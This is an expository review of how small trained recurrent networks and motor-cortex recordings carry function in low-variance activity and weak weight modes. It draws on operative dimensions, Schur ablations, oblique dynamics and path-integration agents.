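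The derivation also makes the small number of column dimensions less surprising. Suppose that, without noise, r always stays in a k-dimensional subspace, and let P be the projection onto it. Then P r = r, so W P r = W r, and the network runs exactly as before with the matrix W P, whose rank is at most k. So if activity is low-dimensional, some low-rank matrix can replace W, regardless of the task or training procedure. Krause and colleagues derive a similar bound. Consistent with it, their networks needed more dimensions when trained to produce up to five sine waves at once or to choose among up to nine inputs, and these tasks also raised the dimension of the activity.

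Krause and colleagues also reduced W by keeping only the part along the leading principal components of x or r. They needed more of these components than operative dimensions to get the same performance. The activity x also contains the direct effects of the input and noise, and the variance of r does not reflect how strongly W acts on r.

### Large pushes and important pushes

The algorithm doesn't use the readout, so the problem in the earlier two-direction example can return. In that example, the recurrent drive has a mean square of 100 along the first direction and 1 along the second, and their readout weights are 0.01 and 1. If neither direction feeds the other, the first operative dimension is the first direction, which barely affects the output.

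This problem disappears with enough dimensions, because a network that reproduces the whole path also reproduces the output. Reproducing the whole path is a stricter criterion than performing the task, so some of the 15 column dimensions may only reproduce activity that the output does not need. The 15 dimensions are sufficient, but a different method might find a smaller set.

The method can also make the opposite mistake and rank a small but decisive drive too low. A state with a drive of length 10 contributes 100 times as much to the squared entries of L as a state with a drive of length 1, even if the first is at a stable endpoint and the second is at the boundary between two choices. The jump at rank 61 was such a case, because a small local change early in the trial decided the result. Krause and colleagues found that adding the first few operative dimensions often made performance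 worse. Those dimensions mostly serve states late in the trial and cannot sustain the dynamics needed earlier. The method therefore measures local changes, as the jump suggested it should, but weights them by size rather than by their effect on the result.

Including sensitivity could correct for this. If the vector s measures how sensitive a later output is to small pushes on each unit, removing direction a changes that output by approximately (dt/τ)(s·a)(aᵀW r). In the example with drives of 100 and 1, using the readout weights as s gives typical changes of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for the first direction and 1 × 1 = 1 for the second, which reverses the ranking. The formula only holds for small changes, so it could still miss the effect of crossing a boundary between two choices.

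For some networks, ranking by drive is clearly better than ranking by activity. In Wan and Rosenbaum's first network, a strong mode cancels most of the input along u, so the activity varies least in that direction. The variance of the drive along u is about 0.83 times that of the input, compared with about a third for a typical perpendicular direction. Operative dimensions would therefore rank u first, although principal components rank it last.

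The row version behaves differently. Removing an input direction a changes the next state by

Δf = (dt/τ) |W a| |aᵀ r|

This is large when Wa is large and the current activity has a large component along a. However, one part of a can satisfy the first condition while a different part satisfies the second. For example, suppose W multiplies the first unit's rate by 10 and the second's by 0.5, and r = (0, 0.8), so the first unit is silent. Without the factor dt/τ, the effects are as follows.

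| Direction removed | Response of W, &#124;W a&#124; | Activity along a | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit, (1, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second unit, (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Mixture, (1, 1)/√2 | 7.1 | 0.57 | 4.0 |

The mixture has ten times the effect of the only active direction. Removing it turns r = (0, 0.8) into an effective input of (−0.4, 0.4), which activates the strong pathway from the silent first unit. The same problem arises when patching finds dormant pathways, and choosing the a with the largest effect favours such mixtures. Here the algorithm would return two mixed directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (almost exactly) (1, −1)/√2, and would need both to reproduce the drive, although keeping the second unit alone would reproduce it perfectly.

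This may partly explain why the row version needed 12 more dimensions than the column version on both tasks. The problem cannot be too severe in these trained networks, because the row dimensions still worked better than the principal components of r.

### How the sampled states affect the result

The global dimensions depend on which states go into L. Krause and colleagues used this dependence to look for parts of W that serve particular conditions. They calculated one set of dimensions from the 60 states sampled in the motion context and another from the 60 sampled in the colour context. The two sets were only weakly aligned, and networks reduced to the dimensions from either context performed poorly in the other. When they divided the samples by choice instead, the two sets were more similar, and the dimensions from one choice worked fairly well for the other.

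The derivation suggests a reason for this pattern. Let the vector c be the firing rates that the context produces, and let m be the change in rates as evidence accumulates. If the opposite choice reverses m, the drives for the two choices are W(c + m) and W(c − m). As m grows during a trial, the drives for each choice span the same plane, defined by W c and W m, so the choices should share their operative dimensions. A different context changes c, and may also change the direction of m, which gives a different plane.

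This agrees with the two line attractors that Mante and colleagues found, one for each context. The two subspaces contain different combinations of the same connections, rather than a separate set of connections for each context. All the units seemed to contribute in both contexts, and there was no obvious division in their individual connections or their contributions to the drive.

The choice of sampled states also affects the results. Dimensions found from random states in state space worked much less well than those found from states on the network's own paths. Sampling too few states along the paths made the results worse, especially for sine generation. Averaging over trials can also cause problems, because the average path can pass through states that no single trial visits. If a unit's activation is +1 on half of the trials and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, so the sample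 omits the drive that the unit supplies on both kinds of trial. For the handwritten digits, where there were many more samples, states from single trials worked slightly better than states from averaged paths.

Finally, Krause and colleagues tested the reduced networks with new noise but the same input conditions as in training, so the deleted weights might matter for other kinds of input. In Hawes and Nolan's path integration study, reward above 99% required at least 224 of the strongest modes, and accurate stopping at new speeds required more than 128 (discussed later under weak weight modes).

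### Deleting couplings in Schur coordinates

Dräger divides W according to how activity patterns persist and drive each other, instead of by strength or recurrent drive. The real Schur decomposition writes

W = Q T Qᵀ

The columns of Q are mutually perpendicular activity patterns. T has zeros below its diagonal, except within two-by-two blocks that describe pairs of rotating patterns. The diagonal and these blocks contain the eigenvalues, which determine how long each pattern lasts and how fast it rotates. The remaining entries above the diagonal are one-way couplings through which patterns in later columns of Q drive those in earlier columns.

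Dräger chooses an order that puts the leading rotating patterns first and the remaining patterns, called the complement, after them. The couplings then fall into three blocks: those within the leading group, those from the complement to the leading group, and those within the complement. For each ablation, Dräger sets one block of T to zero, converts the result back to a recurrent matrix and runs the network with its original input weights and readout. Deleting couplings outside the diagonal blocks leaves every eigenvalue of W unchanged, so any effect on the behaviour comes from changing how patterns drive each other.

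In the copy task, the network must replay a sequence of fixed length on its own. In a network with an ordinary dense recurrent matrix, deleting some couplings barely affected the replay, while deleting others changed it sharply. Dräger concludes that this network solves the task through couplings that involve the complement.

A second copy network was almost unaffected by the same deletions. Its recurrent matrix came from a Cayley transform, which turns a matrix with A = −Aᵀ into an orthogonal one. Orthogonal matrices are normal, and a normal matrix has no couplings between patterns in its Schur form, so there was probably little to delete. The result confirms that the task does not require such couplings, but it is weak evidence about how well a network tolerates losing couplings it uses.

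Networks needed different couplings for flip-flop memory, sine generation and context-dependent integration. Dräger distinguishes harmless ablations, which preserve the output only approximately and on the inputs tested, from exact symmetries of the weights, which preserve it exactly for every input. Renumbering the units along with all their connections is one such symmetry.

The two-dimensional matrix from the fixed-point section shows how the same coupling can be harmless or essential:

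A = [[1, −1], [0, 0.5]]

This matrix is already in Schur form, and the −1 is its only coupling. Deleting it doesn't change the network's response to the input (0.2, 0), because that input never activates the second pattern. With the input (2, 1), the original network retains nothing, but the altered one retains 2 in the first coordinate. The coupling is tolerated variation if the task distribution contains only inputs of the first kind, but functional if inputs of the second kind also occur.

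The Schur form also depends on the order of the patterns. If the decaying pattern comes first, the same matrix has a coupling of size 1 from the persistent pattern to the decaying one, and deleting that coupling gives a different network. The table shows what remains in the first coordinate after a long time.

| | Input (2, 1) | Input (0.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | 0 | 0.2 |
| Coupling deleted, persistent pattern first | 2 | 0.2 |
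| Coupling deleted, decaying pattern first | 0 | 0.04 |

In one order, the network can no longer discard the large input after the deletion, while in the other it still discards that input but stores the small one less strongly. Using a fixed order makes networks easier to compare, but the results still apply to blocks defined by that order.

Dräger's evidence comes from one-layer tanh networks on four simple tasks: copying, flip-flop memory, sine generation and context-dependent integration. The networks compared across tasks were trained separately, and even the two copy networks responded differently to the same ablations, so some of the differences between tasks may come from the particular solution each network learned. Training many networks on each task, or testing one network that performs several tasks, would help separate the effects of the task from those of the learned solution.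 If deleting a whole block changes nothing, the network needs none of the couplings in that block while the others remain, but if performance collapses, only a few of the deleted couplings may be responsible.

### Moving through the weights without changing the behaviour

Deletion tests only one change along each direction. Huang, Ostrow and Lu (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, instead follow paths through weight space along which the network keeps its function. Near a well-trained network, where the loss has almost no slope, a small weight change δ raises the loss by about

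½ δᵀ H δ

where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Directions with H δ = 0, which form the null space of H, leave the loss unchanged to this order.

Flat directions can curve, so a long straight step may leave the set of solutions. For example, a model with weights a and b and loss (ab − 1)² has the flat direction (1, −1) at a = b = 1. A step of 0.5 along it gives a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, so ab falls to 0.75. Following the curve ab = 1 instead leads to solutions such as a = 2 and b = 0.5, where the loss is still zero. A weight can therefore change a lot without raising the loss if other weights change with it, but ablating that weight alone would not reveal this.

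When Huang and colleagues applied the method to recurrent networks trained on a memory task, the networks developed very different representations and dynamics while their behaviour stayed the same. A network can therefore perform the task with several different hidden-state paths. Operative dimensions are the directions needed to reproduce the original path, so they can include weight structure that the behaviour does not require.

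Weight structure with no effect on present behaviour can also record past training. Ger and Barak trained a linear rank-one network on one task, then on a second, and then on the first again. After ordinary gradient descent, all the overlaps returned to their original values, including those that do not determine the output. Those overlaps did not drift because gradient descent conserves a certain combination of the network's weights. Adding noise to the training targets removed this restriction, and they drifted, while the overlaps that determine the output stayed almost the same.

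This matters for Krause and colleagues' proposal to use operative dimensions to protect the functional part of W while the network learns a new task, so that it does not forget the old one. Protecting that part should preserve the old behaviour on the inputs used to find it. But the rest of W can still affect learning, so two networks with the same protected part might learn the new task differently.

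## Outputs carried by low-variance activity

Operative dimensions, like principal components, can give a low rank to the directions that produce the output. The two-direction example in the first section has its output in a low-variance direction by construction. *Aligned and oblique dynamics* (Schuessler et al.) showed that ordinary training can also produce such networks, and that whether it does depends largely on the size of the readout weights before training.

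### Readout size and correlation

Take a network with one output z, readout weights w and activations x. (The readout here acts on the activations, not the firing rates.) The output is

z = w·x = ρ |w| |x|

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two vectors and ρ, the correlation, is the cosine of the angle between them. The task fixes z, so a network with longer readout weights needs either a smaller correlation or weaker activity.

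Suppose the network has 400 units, each with an activation of +1 or −1, so the length of x is √400 = 20. The table shows three ways to produce the required output of 1.

| Length of w | Length of x | Size of each activation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

The first row shows what Schuessler and colleagues call aligned dynamics. The readout weights point along the leading principal components, so the largest part of the activity produces the output. The second row shows oblique dynamics, where the leading components are almost perpendicular to the readout. Two random directions in a 400-dimensional space also have a typical correlation of 0.05, so an oblique readout is about as unrelated to the largest part of the activity as a random direction is.

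The third row combines long readout weights with weak activity. The equation allows this, but such a network cannot cope with noise.

### Why the activity cannot stay weak

Schuessler and colleagues first trained 512-unit networks with long readout weights to produce two cycles of a sine wave, without adding noise. When the initial recurrent weights were weak, the network developed a tiny oscillation, which disappeared when the researchers added noise after training. When the initial weights were strong, the activity was chaotic both before and after training. Training changed the chaotic path just enough for the readout to trace a sine wave, but the output did not continue the wave beyond the trained interval.

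The low-rank theory shows why weak activity is fragile. As in the rank-one network that stores one bit, a non-zero state lasts only if the mode's overlap times the average slope equals 1. This requires an overlap of 1.60 for activations of size 1, but only 1.002 for activations of size 0.05, where the units are almost linear. After a small push along the stored direction, the state returns at a rate of 1 − 1/overlap², which gives a time constant of 1.6τ for the strong state and about 250τ for the weak one. Noise can therefore easily push the weak state past zero and into the state that represents the opposite answer.

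Training with noise favours stronger activity, so the correlation has to fall if the readout weights keep their length. In a 1,024-unit network that learned to hold an output of +1 or −1, the activations reached a typical size of about 0.7 and the correlation fell to about 0.05. These numbers fit the equation, since 0.05 × 1 × 0.7 × √1024 is about 1.1, close to the required output size of 1. In the sine networks, noise during training eliminated both fragile solutions, and the activity instead followed a full-sized loop almost perpendicular to the readout.

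Feedforward networks with large output weights can keep the kind of solution that noise eliminates in recurrent networks. Because the output weights amplify any change in the hidden layers, tiny changes are enough to learn the task, and the network stays close to its random starting point. Machine learning researchers call this lazy learning. It works because a feedforward network computes its hidden activity anew from each input, so a disturbance passes through only once. In a recurrent network, the disturbance carries over to the next step, and chaotic dynamics amplify it.

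Recurrence alone does not produce the oblique regime either. Schuessler and colleagues also analysed a linear recurrent network in which a constant input maintains the activity. The network made only a small, lazy correction to its average state. Oblique dynamics seem to require nonlinear activity that the network sustains by itself.

### Opposite outputs from similar activity

In the cycling task, a brief input pulse determines whether the network's two outputs should rotate clockwise or anticlockwise. Schuessler and colleagues trained only the recurrent weights of two 256-unit networks, one with small readout weights and one with large ones. They then tried to reconstruct the output from the leading principal components. R² is the proportion of the output's variance that the reconstruction captures.

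| | Aligned network | Oblique network |
|---|---|---|
| R² from two components | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Components needed for R² above 0.9 | 2 | 8 |
| Components holding 90% of the activity variance | 4 | 5 |

Activity variance alone barely distinguishes the networks. A good reconstruction of the oblique network's output requires eight components, but the usual rule of keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance would keep only five.

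The direction of rotation differs too. In the aligned network, the activity in the first two components reverses when the output reverses. In the oblique network, it rotates the same way in both conditions, and the reversal appears only in components with little variance. A simple state with this property is

(10 cos t, 10 sin t, cos t, ± sin t)

where the sign depends on the condition. The first two coordinates hold 99% of the variance and are identical in both conditions, while a readout of the last two rotates in opposite directions. Anyone who plotted only the leading plane would conclude that the network ignores the instruction.

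The leading components also affect how the network behaves. Schuessler and colleagues pushed the state once, either along a readout direction or along a leading component, and let the network continue. In the oblique network, a push along the readout made the output jump to about 80, although the target never exceeds 1. The output later returned to its original course. A push of the same size along the first component permanently shifted the timing of the rotation. In the aligned network, both pushes had lasting effects.

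In the oblique network, the small components produce the output and the large ones help maintain its timing. The pushes were 34 units long, more than twice the length of a state with all 256 activations at ±1. The difference between the directions did not depend on this size, because the researchers also compared the later errors over a range of sizes. The oblique network's response also agrees with simulations of networks that generate the muscle activity of pedalling monkeys, reported by Saxena, Russo and colleagues (2022) in *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies*.

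### Five tasks and many solutions

Schuessler and colleagues repeated the comparison on five tasks. The tasks were cycling, three-bit flip-flop memory, context-dependent decisions, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and generating a sine wave of a given frequency. For each task, they trained five networks that started with small readout weights and five that started with large ones. This time, training could change all the weights. On every task, the correlations were small in the networks that started with large readout weights and large in the others. Large readout weights also increased the number of components needed to reconstruct the output much more than the number needed to describe the activity.

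Training could have removed the difference by changing the readout weights. The small weights did grow, but they remained much smaller than the large ones. When a reviewer asked why, Schuessler and colleagues had no full explanation, but replied that small changes to the recurrent weights are enough to solve these tasks, and that the result depends on the training algorithm. Plain gradient descent with small readout weights tends to change only the readout, and often fails. They used Adam, which rescales the gradients and so shifts more of the learning to the recurrent weights.

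Standard software starts with large readout weights, so researchers who keep this default will probably get oblique networks if they train with noise, and may get unstable ones if they don't. The contrast between the regimes is weaker when the initial recurrent weights are small enough for activity to die away.

Oblique networks trained on the same task also differed more from each other than aligned ones did. To measure this, the researchers rotated one network's activity to match another's as closely as possible and calculated the remaining angle between them. The gap between the regimes was largest for cycling and smallest for the flip-flop task. Splitting the activity into a leading and a trailing part suggests why:

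z = |w| (ρ_lead |x_lead| + ρ_trail |x_trail|)

Suppose the leading part has length 20 and the trailing part has length 2. With readout weights of length 0.05, the trailing part can contribute at most 0.1 to the output, so the leading part has to follow the target. With readout weights of length 1, the trailing part can contribute up to 2, which is enough to produce an output of 1 by itself. The leading part is then free to vary from one network to the next. But an oblique network can instead use a small projection of its leading activity as the output.

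The task can also affect alignment. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), 150-unit networks learned to imitate random processes that switch between hidden states. Their activity circled in a plane, and the readout directions aligned less with that plane as the number of hidden states rose from two to five. The paper interprets this to mean that the networks reuse the same large oscillation and encode the finer distinctions in small changes on top of it. The trend is based on three networks for each number of states.

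### Suppressing noise along the output

Large readout weights amplify noise as well as signal. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction, readout weights of length 1 pass on noise of 0.2 to the output, compared with 0.01 for weights of length 0.05. Schuessler and colleagues found that oblique networks learn to reduce this noise through negative feedback along the readout direction.

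The linear case shows how. Let the readout w have length one and let the recurrent weights be

W = λ w wᵀ

If noise alone gives the activity a variance of σ² in each direction, the feedback changes the variance along w to σ²/(1 − λ). At λ = −10, the variance of the output noise is one eleventh of what it would be without feedback. Gradient descent on the output error therefore makes λ negative. The resulting mode is the same kind that suppressed activity in Wan and Rosenbaum's network, but here training creates it and aligns it with the readout.

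Learning this feedback is slow. After n training steps with learning rate η, the variance is

σ² / (1 + 3ησ²n)^(1/3)

The variance falls to a half when 3ησ²n = 7 and to a quarter when 3ησ²n = 63, which takes nine times as long. The network learns the correct average output much faster, so if training stops as soon as the average looks right, the noise suppression may barely have started.

In the nonlinear network, the feedback also limits how strong the activity becomes. If λ₊ is the strength of the positive feedback that sustains the main activity, the remaining output noise is approximately σ²/(1 − λ/λ₊). With λ = −5, this is 0.29σ² when λ₊ is 2 but 0.44σ² when λ₊ is 4. Stronger activity saturates the units, which weakens the negative feedback. The error is lowest at an intermediate activity strength, because activity is unstable if it is too weak and lets more noise through if it is too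 strong.

Across the five tasks, trial-to-trial fluctuations in the oblique networks were smaller along the output directions than along random directions. In the aligned networks, fluctuations were larger along the output directions, because the feedback that sustains the leading components also amplifies noise along those components. Oblique networks therefore suppress noise along their output directions, which makes an analysis that discards low-variance directions especially likely to discard the output directions.

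Training can also turn the readout away from noisy directions. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (2026) describes an early phase of learning in which the input and readout weights along each direction reinforce each other, while noise in that direction shrinks the readout weight. The weights grow fastest in the directions with the least noise. This theory assumes small initial weights, whereas the oblique networks start with large readout weights.

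### Muscle commands in motor cortex

The cycling task comes from *Motor Cortex Embeds Muscle-like Commands in an Untangled Population Response* (Russo, Bittner and colleagues, 2018). Two monkeys turned a hand pedal forwards or backwards while the researchers recorded from motor cortex and the arm muscles. In the first two principal components, muscle activity rotated in opposite directions for the two movements, but neural activity rotated in the same direction.

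The neural activity still contained the muscle commands. Russo (2019), in *Neural Dynamics and the Geometry of Population Activity*, reports that a linear model could predict muscle activity from neural activity with an R² of about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for predicting neural activity from muscle activity. In the examples shown, the direction in neural activity that best predicted a muscle had about a tenth as much variance as each of the two leading components. Russo compares this to a record player, where the needle's small movements carry the music, not the record's large rotation.

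Russo explains the large rotation as a way to prevent tangling, which occurs when two similar states have to lead to very different next states. Suppose the muscles need the two signals cos t and sin 2t. These trace a figure of eight, which passes through its centre in two different directions. In a network with no other activity, the state at the centre would not determine which direction comes next. Adding a third signal, β sin t, which the readout can give zero weight, separates the two passes by 2β. Russo measures tangling by dividing the squared difference in velocity by the squared distance between the states (plus a small constant). Ignoring the constant, tangling at the crossing is 4/(4β²) = 1/β², so raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduces it from 100 to 1.

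When Russo trained networks to follow such paths, the networks with less tangled paths tolerated more noise. In the monkeys, neural activity was less tangled than muscle activity at 99.9% of moments in one animal and 96.6% in the other. Russo also ran a computer search for activity that could produce the recorded muscle signals with little tangling. In most solutions, the forward and backward paths partly shared a plane, and in nearly all of those solutions, the activity rotated in the same direction for both conditions, as the recorded neural activity did.

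In both accounts, the large activity helps keep the network stable, but they differ on how much its form matters. Russo predicts the shared rotation from the need to avoid tangling, whereas Schuessler and colleagues allow that some features of the large activity could come from the random starting weights. The agreement between the two monkeys favours Russo's account, though two animals are too few to establish how much individuals vary.

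### How aligned are real recordings?

Schuessler and colleagues applied their measures to public neural recordings from monkeys. For arm movements, they estimated the readout weights by fitting hand or finger velocity to the neural activity. In brain-computer interface experiments, the monkey controls a cursor with its neural activity, and the experimenter sets the readout. The last column gives the number of components needed to reach 90% of the best possible fit to the velocity, divided by the number needed to explain 90% of the activity variance.

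| Recording | Correlation | Ratio of components |
|---|---|---|
| Pedalling | 0.04–0.07 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Reaching to targets or through a maze | 0.13 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Brain-computer interface | 0.17–0.23 | 0.03–0.06 (two largest of three data sets) |

A reviewer objected that the last result follows from the experimental design, because experimenters build the decoder from the leading components. Schuessler and colleagues agreed, saying they had expected alignment there and used these recordings as a reference for the others. This use is reasonable, but the interface results are therefore not evidence that the brain prefers aligned dynamics.

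A second reviewer pointed out that every ratio in the recordings is below 1. In the simulated cycling networks, the ratio was 8/5 = 1.6 for the oblique network and at most 2/4 = 0.5 for the aligned one, so even the pedalling data are closer to the aligned example. The researchers then weakened their wording and now only rank the data sets from more to less aligned. This ranking is also uncertain because the number of recorded neurons affects the comparison. Random directions have a correlation of about 0.1 when 100 neurons are recorded, but 0.05 when 400 are. The fitted weights also may not match the connections through which motor cortex affects the muscles.

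A brain-computer interface could provide a better test if the experimenter placed the readout outside the leading components. In earlier experiments of this kind, monkeys took longer to learn, and their neural activity partly rotated towards the readout. Schuessler and colleagues suggest changing the length of the readout weights as well, since their theory predicts that longer weights produce more oblique activity. Pedalling may be a good task for this. *Cortical Control of Virtual Self-Motion Using Task-Specific Subspaces* (2022) describes an interface for it, and Schuessler and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the best decoding directions are only weakly correlated with the leading components.

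Recordings from mice also show a small command-like signal. Kirk, Cai and Sauerbrei (2025), in *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program*, recorded 5,596 neurons as mice on a treadmill stepped over obstacles. A preparatory signal that rose before the obstacle accounted for 38% of the variance, two signals that followed the rhythm of walking accounted for 13%, and a signal with the timing of a command to lift the forelimb accounted for 1%. The command-like signal is active on only one step in seven, which limits its variance, but the preparatory signal is also brief and accounts for far more. Kirk and colleagues identified the command by its timing, so its effect on the limb remains an inference. Their results also suggest that low tangling in a region's activity is not enough to show that the region generates a movement pattern. The cortical rhythm has little tangling during ordinary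 walking, yet the spinal cord generates the walking pattern and mice can walk without motor cortex.

If most of the variance is unrelated to the movement, very different neural states should accompany similar movements. Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2025), in *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, found this in a pedalling monkey. They divided all distances by the average distance between states. When two moments differed by less than 0.1 in the pedal's position and speed, the neural states could be anywhere from 0.02 to 1.46 apart. Very different movements never had very similar neural states. When the movements differed by about 2, the neural states were always at least 0.53 apart. A linear decoder can ignore the irrelevant dimensions, but doing so discards most of the signal. Perkins and colleagues instead matched the activity to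 whole stored trajectories, and across several data sets this beat flexible machine learning methods in 37 of 42 comparisons. Large components can therefore help a decoder identify the movement even if the muscles receive little direct input from them.

Evidence from vision is more preliminary. *Low-variance dimensions of cortical activity carry behaviorally relevant information* (Han and Bonner, 2026), a conference abstract, applied principal component analysis to brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. It asked 80 participants which of two groups of images, taken from different ranges of components, was more similar to a reference image. Components 10 to 100 were as relevant to these judgements as components 1 to 10, although the later ones had no obvious meaning. This shows that low-variance activity in visual cortex reflects similarities that people can see. Because the study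 did not alter that activity, it cannot show whether people's judgements depend on it.

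## Weak weight modes that correct errors

Low-variance activity can carry a network's output, and Hawes and Nolan argue that weak weight modes can matter just as much. In the agents they trained to find a reward zone by path integration, a few strong modes of W keep a running estimate of location. They conclude that hundreds of weaker modes correct this estimate. They have fair evidence for the correction but much weaker evidence that it takes hundreds of modes, because they counted the modes in order of strength.

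### The agents and their task

The track is 200 units long. The reward zone lies between 95 and 105, and a "black box" covers the first and last 30 units. At each step, the agent either stops or moves forward at a randomly drawn speed, which the network receives as an input at the next step. Other inputs signal the black box and the reward, and on some trials a cue marks the zone. Without the cue, the agent can find the zone only by adding up its speeds. During training, the agent earned 20 points for stopping in the zone and lost 0.2 for an unnecessary stop.

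Hawes and Nolan trained networks of 64 to 512 units and kept the 92 that earned more than 95% of the possible reward. Most of the detailed results come from one network of 512 ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Four feedforward layers turn the hidden state into a choice between stopping and going.

To test generalisation, Hawes and Nolan halved or doubled all the speeds without further training. The agents had learned to track distance rather than count steps, which would have made them stop far too early at half speed. They also had to remember their location while standing still. When the speed input is zero, the network has an approximate line attractor for locations before the reward zone. A network trained on a version of the task without zero speeds did not retain its location when it stopped, so this memory also depends on the training task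 distribution.

### The low-dimensional activity clamp

Hawes and Nolan tested the principal components of the activity with a procedure they call the low-dimensional activity clamp.

1. Run the trained network for 5,000 steps and calculate the mean hidden state and the principal components, without averaging over trials.
2. In a new run, let the network update its hidden state, subtract the mean and measure the position along each component.
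3. Set the position along the chosen components to a fixed value and leave the others alone.
4. Convert the result back to unit activities and add the mean.
5. Pass this edited state to the layers that choose the action and to the network's next update.

The clamp acts at every step, so the network cannot recover. Clamping a component at zero holds it at its average.

Hawes and Nolan kept only the first few components and clamped the rest at zero. Four components were enough to track location, but the agent needed 15 to stop reliably enough to earn over 99% of the reward, and more than 35 under new speed distributions.

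The components with the most variance are clearly functional here, because clamping the first two controls where the agent stops. Hawes and Nolan tested this with values from 100 locations. But variance was a poor guide to the importance of the rest, as the 93% drop from clamping the sixth component showed. The units' activity stayed within its normal range under that clamp, so an abnormal state is an unlikely explanation. (Clamping the fifth component made the simulation fail, so its effect is unknown.)

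The result was similar for single units. Hawes and Nolan silenced each unit's recurrent output in turn and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. Silencing units that contributed equally to the leading components could move it by markedly different amounts.

### How many of the strongest modes the agents need

The clamp changes the activity but not the weights. To test the weights, Hawes and Nolan kept the k strongest modes of the weight matrix W and deleted the rest. The five strongest of the 512 modes were enough to get over 75% of the reward, but getting over 99% required at least 224. At half speed, a network with 128 modes failed on uncued trials.

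To see why the speeds matter, suppose the average speed in training is 3 units per step, and at speed v the strongest modes alone add 0.8v + 0.6 per step to the location estimate. This is exact at a speed of 3, too much at lower speeds and too little at higher ones. Suppose also that the estimate is exact when the agent leaves the black box at 30, and the agent stops when the estimate reaches 100.

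| Speeds | Average speed | Average step in the estimate | Where the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 3 | 3.0 | 100 |
| Halved | 1.5 | 1.8 | 88 |
| Doubled | 6 | 5.4 | 108 |

At the training speeds, the errors on fast and slow steps mostly cancel. If the speed has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is off by about one unit after the 23 steps to the zone, which is 10 units wide. At other speeds the errors all have the same sign, and the agent misses the zone. The missing correction is 0.2v − 0.6 per step. It averages zero in training and has one twenty-fifth of the variance of the speed, so it would be easy to dismiss when analysing trained behaviour. The agent does not need it on cued trials, because the cue marks the zone.

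### Correction within a single step

Hawes and Nolan looked for such a correction directly. They started the network from its state at a known location, applied a range of speed inputs and ran it for one step, with either all of W or only its two strongest modes. They compared the activity along each leading mode's output direction with the value expected for the agent's location, which they extrapolated from the average speed.

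The speed input at first left an error in the leading modes. With all of W, the next update removed most of it. With only two modes, an error remained that depended on both speed and location. Hawes and Nolan conclude that the later modes correct the error.

This correction has to work indirectly. In the notation used earlier, mode i has strength s_i, input direction q_i and output direction p_i. The output directions are mutually perpendicular, so the recurrent input along p₁ is

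p₁ᵀ W h = s₁ (q₁·h)

No other mode appears in this formula, so cutting W to rank two does not change the recurrent input along p₁ and p₂. In a linear network, the single-step test would therefore show no difference. In the ReLU network, the weak modes must cause the difference by changing which units are above zero.

For example, suppose a strong mode gives two units the input (1, 1) and a weaker mode adds the perpendicular input (2, −2). The total is (3, −1), which the ReLU turns into (3, 0). The two activities now sum to 3, compared with 2 for the strong mode alone. The weaker mode has changed the activity along the strong mode's output direction without adding any input in that direction. In a large network, many units may be close enough to zero for small inputs to have this effect.

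A weak mode can also act more directly over two steps. It produces activity along its own output direction, and a strong mode receives that activity as input at the next step.

### Cutting the connections between modes

To study these routes, Hawes and Nolan rewrote W in coordinates given by the modes' output directions. In these coordinates, the connection from mode j to mode i is

p_iᵀ W p_j = s_i (q_i·p_j)

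The entries with i = j are self-connections, which let activity along a mode's output direction persist. The others pass activity from one mode to another. Hawes and Nolan set chosen entries to zero, converted the matrix back, and ran the agent on uncued trials at half speed.

Accurate path integration needed both strong self-connections in the modes that track location and input to these modes from the later ones. As Hawes and Nolan removed the inputs to mode 1 or 2, starting with those from the weakest modes, the reward fell rapidly to zero. When they removed the inputs to later modes instead, the reward stayed above 99%.

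This experiment cuts the inputs to mode 1 and leaves the weak modes in place. The formula for a connection contains the strength and input direction of the receiving mode, so the cut changes only mode 1, which can no longer read activity along certain directions. The result shows that mode 1 has to read this activity. The weak modes are not necessarily its source, since some of it could come from the speed input or from the ReLU.

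### The same test in a maze

In a second task, agents moved through a two-dimensional maze in which each of five context signals indicated a different reward zone. They could move in eight directions or stop. After the reward they had to go on to a fixed end point, and every step carried a small penalty.

The first two principal components explained 66% of the variance and encoded location. With the 16 strongest weight modes, the agent reached its best performance on cued trials and partly recovered on uncued ones. With 64, it earned the maximum reward on both. But at rank 64, a decoder explained less than 70% of the variance in location, and the agent completed fewer trials in the same time. Both measures kept improving as Hawes and Nolan restored more modes. The rank an agent needs therefore also depends on whether it is tested on finding the reward or on taking an efficient route to it.

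The single-step test gave a similar result to the one on the track. With all of W, the error along the first mode stayed below 0.2 units of activity at all speeds, but with W reduced to rank two, it exceeded 1.0. The correction is therefore less likely to be specific to the straight track, though both tasks involve path integration and the two networks had nearly the same architecture.

### Why ordering by strength overstates the number

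Hawes and Nolan's clamping experiment suggests that accurate path integration does not require high-rank connectivity, at least for the speeds used in training, although they conclude that it does. Let Π be the projection onto the 15 leading principal components. Clamping everything else at its average is equivalent to replacing W with WΠ, adding a fixed input and restricting the readout to the same 15 components. WΠ has rank at most 15, as in the earlier argument that low-dimensional activity needs only a low-rank matrix, and the agent still earns over 99% of the reward. When modes are instead kept in order of strength, the same performance takes at least 224 of them.

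Both numbers can be right, because a function can depend on a single direction that is spread across many modes. Suppose the network has to respond to activity along a direction d that overlaps equally with the input directions of 300 equally weak modes. The full response requires all 300 modes, and keeping 150 of them preserves only half of the squared response. But the rank-one matrix (W d)dᵀ alone gives the full response to d. All 512 modes can contribute to WΠ in this way, so the weak modes may well be necessary in the trained matrix even though their function has low rank.

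Even 15 may be too high, since Krause and colleagues needed fewer operative dimensions than principal components.

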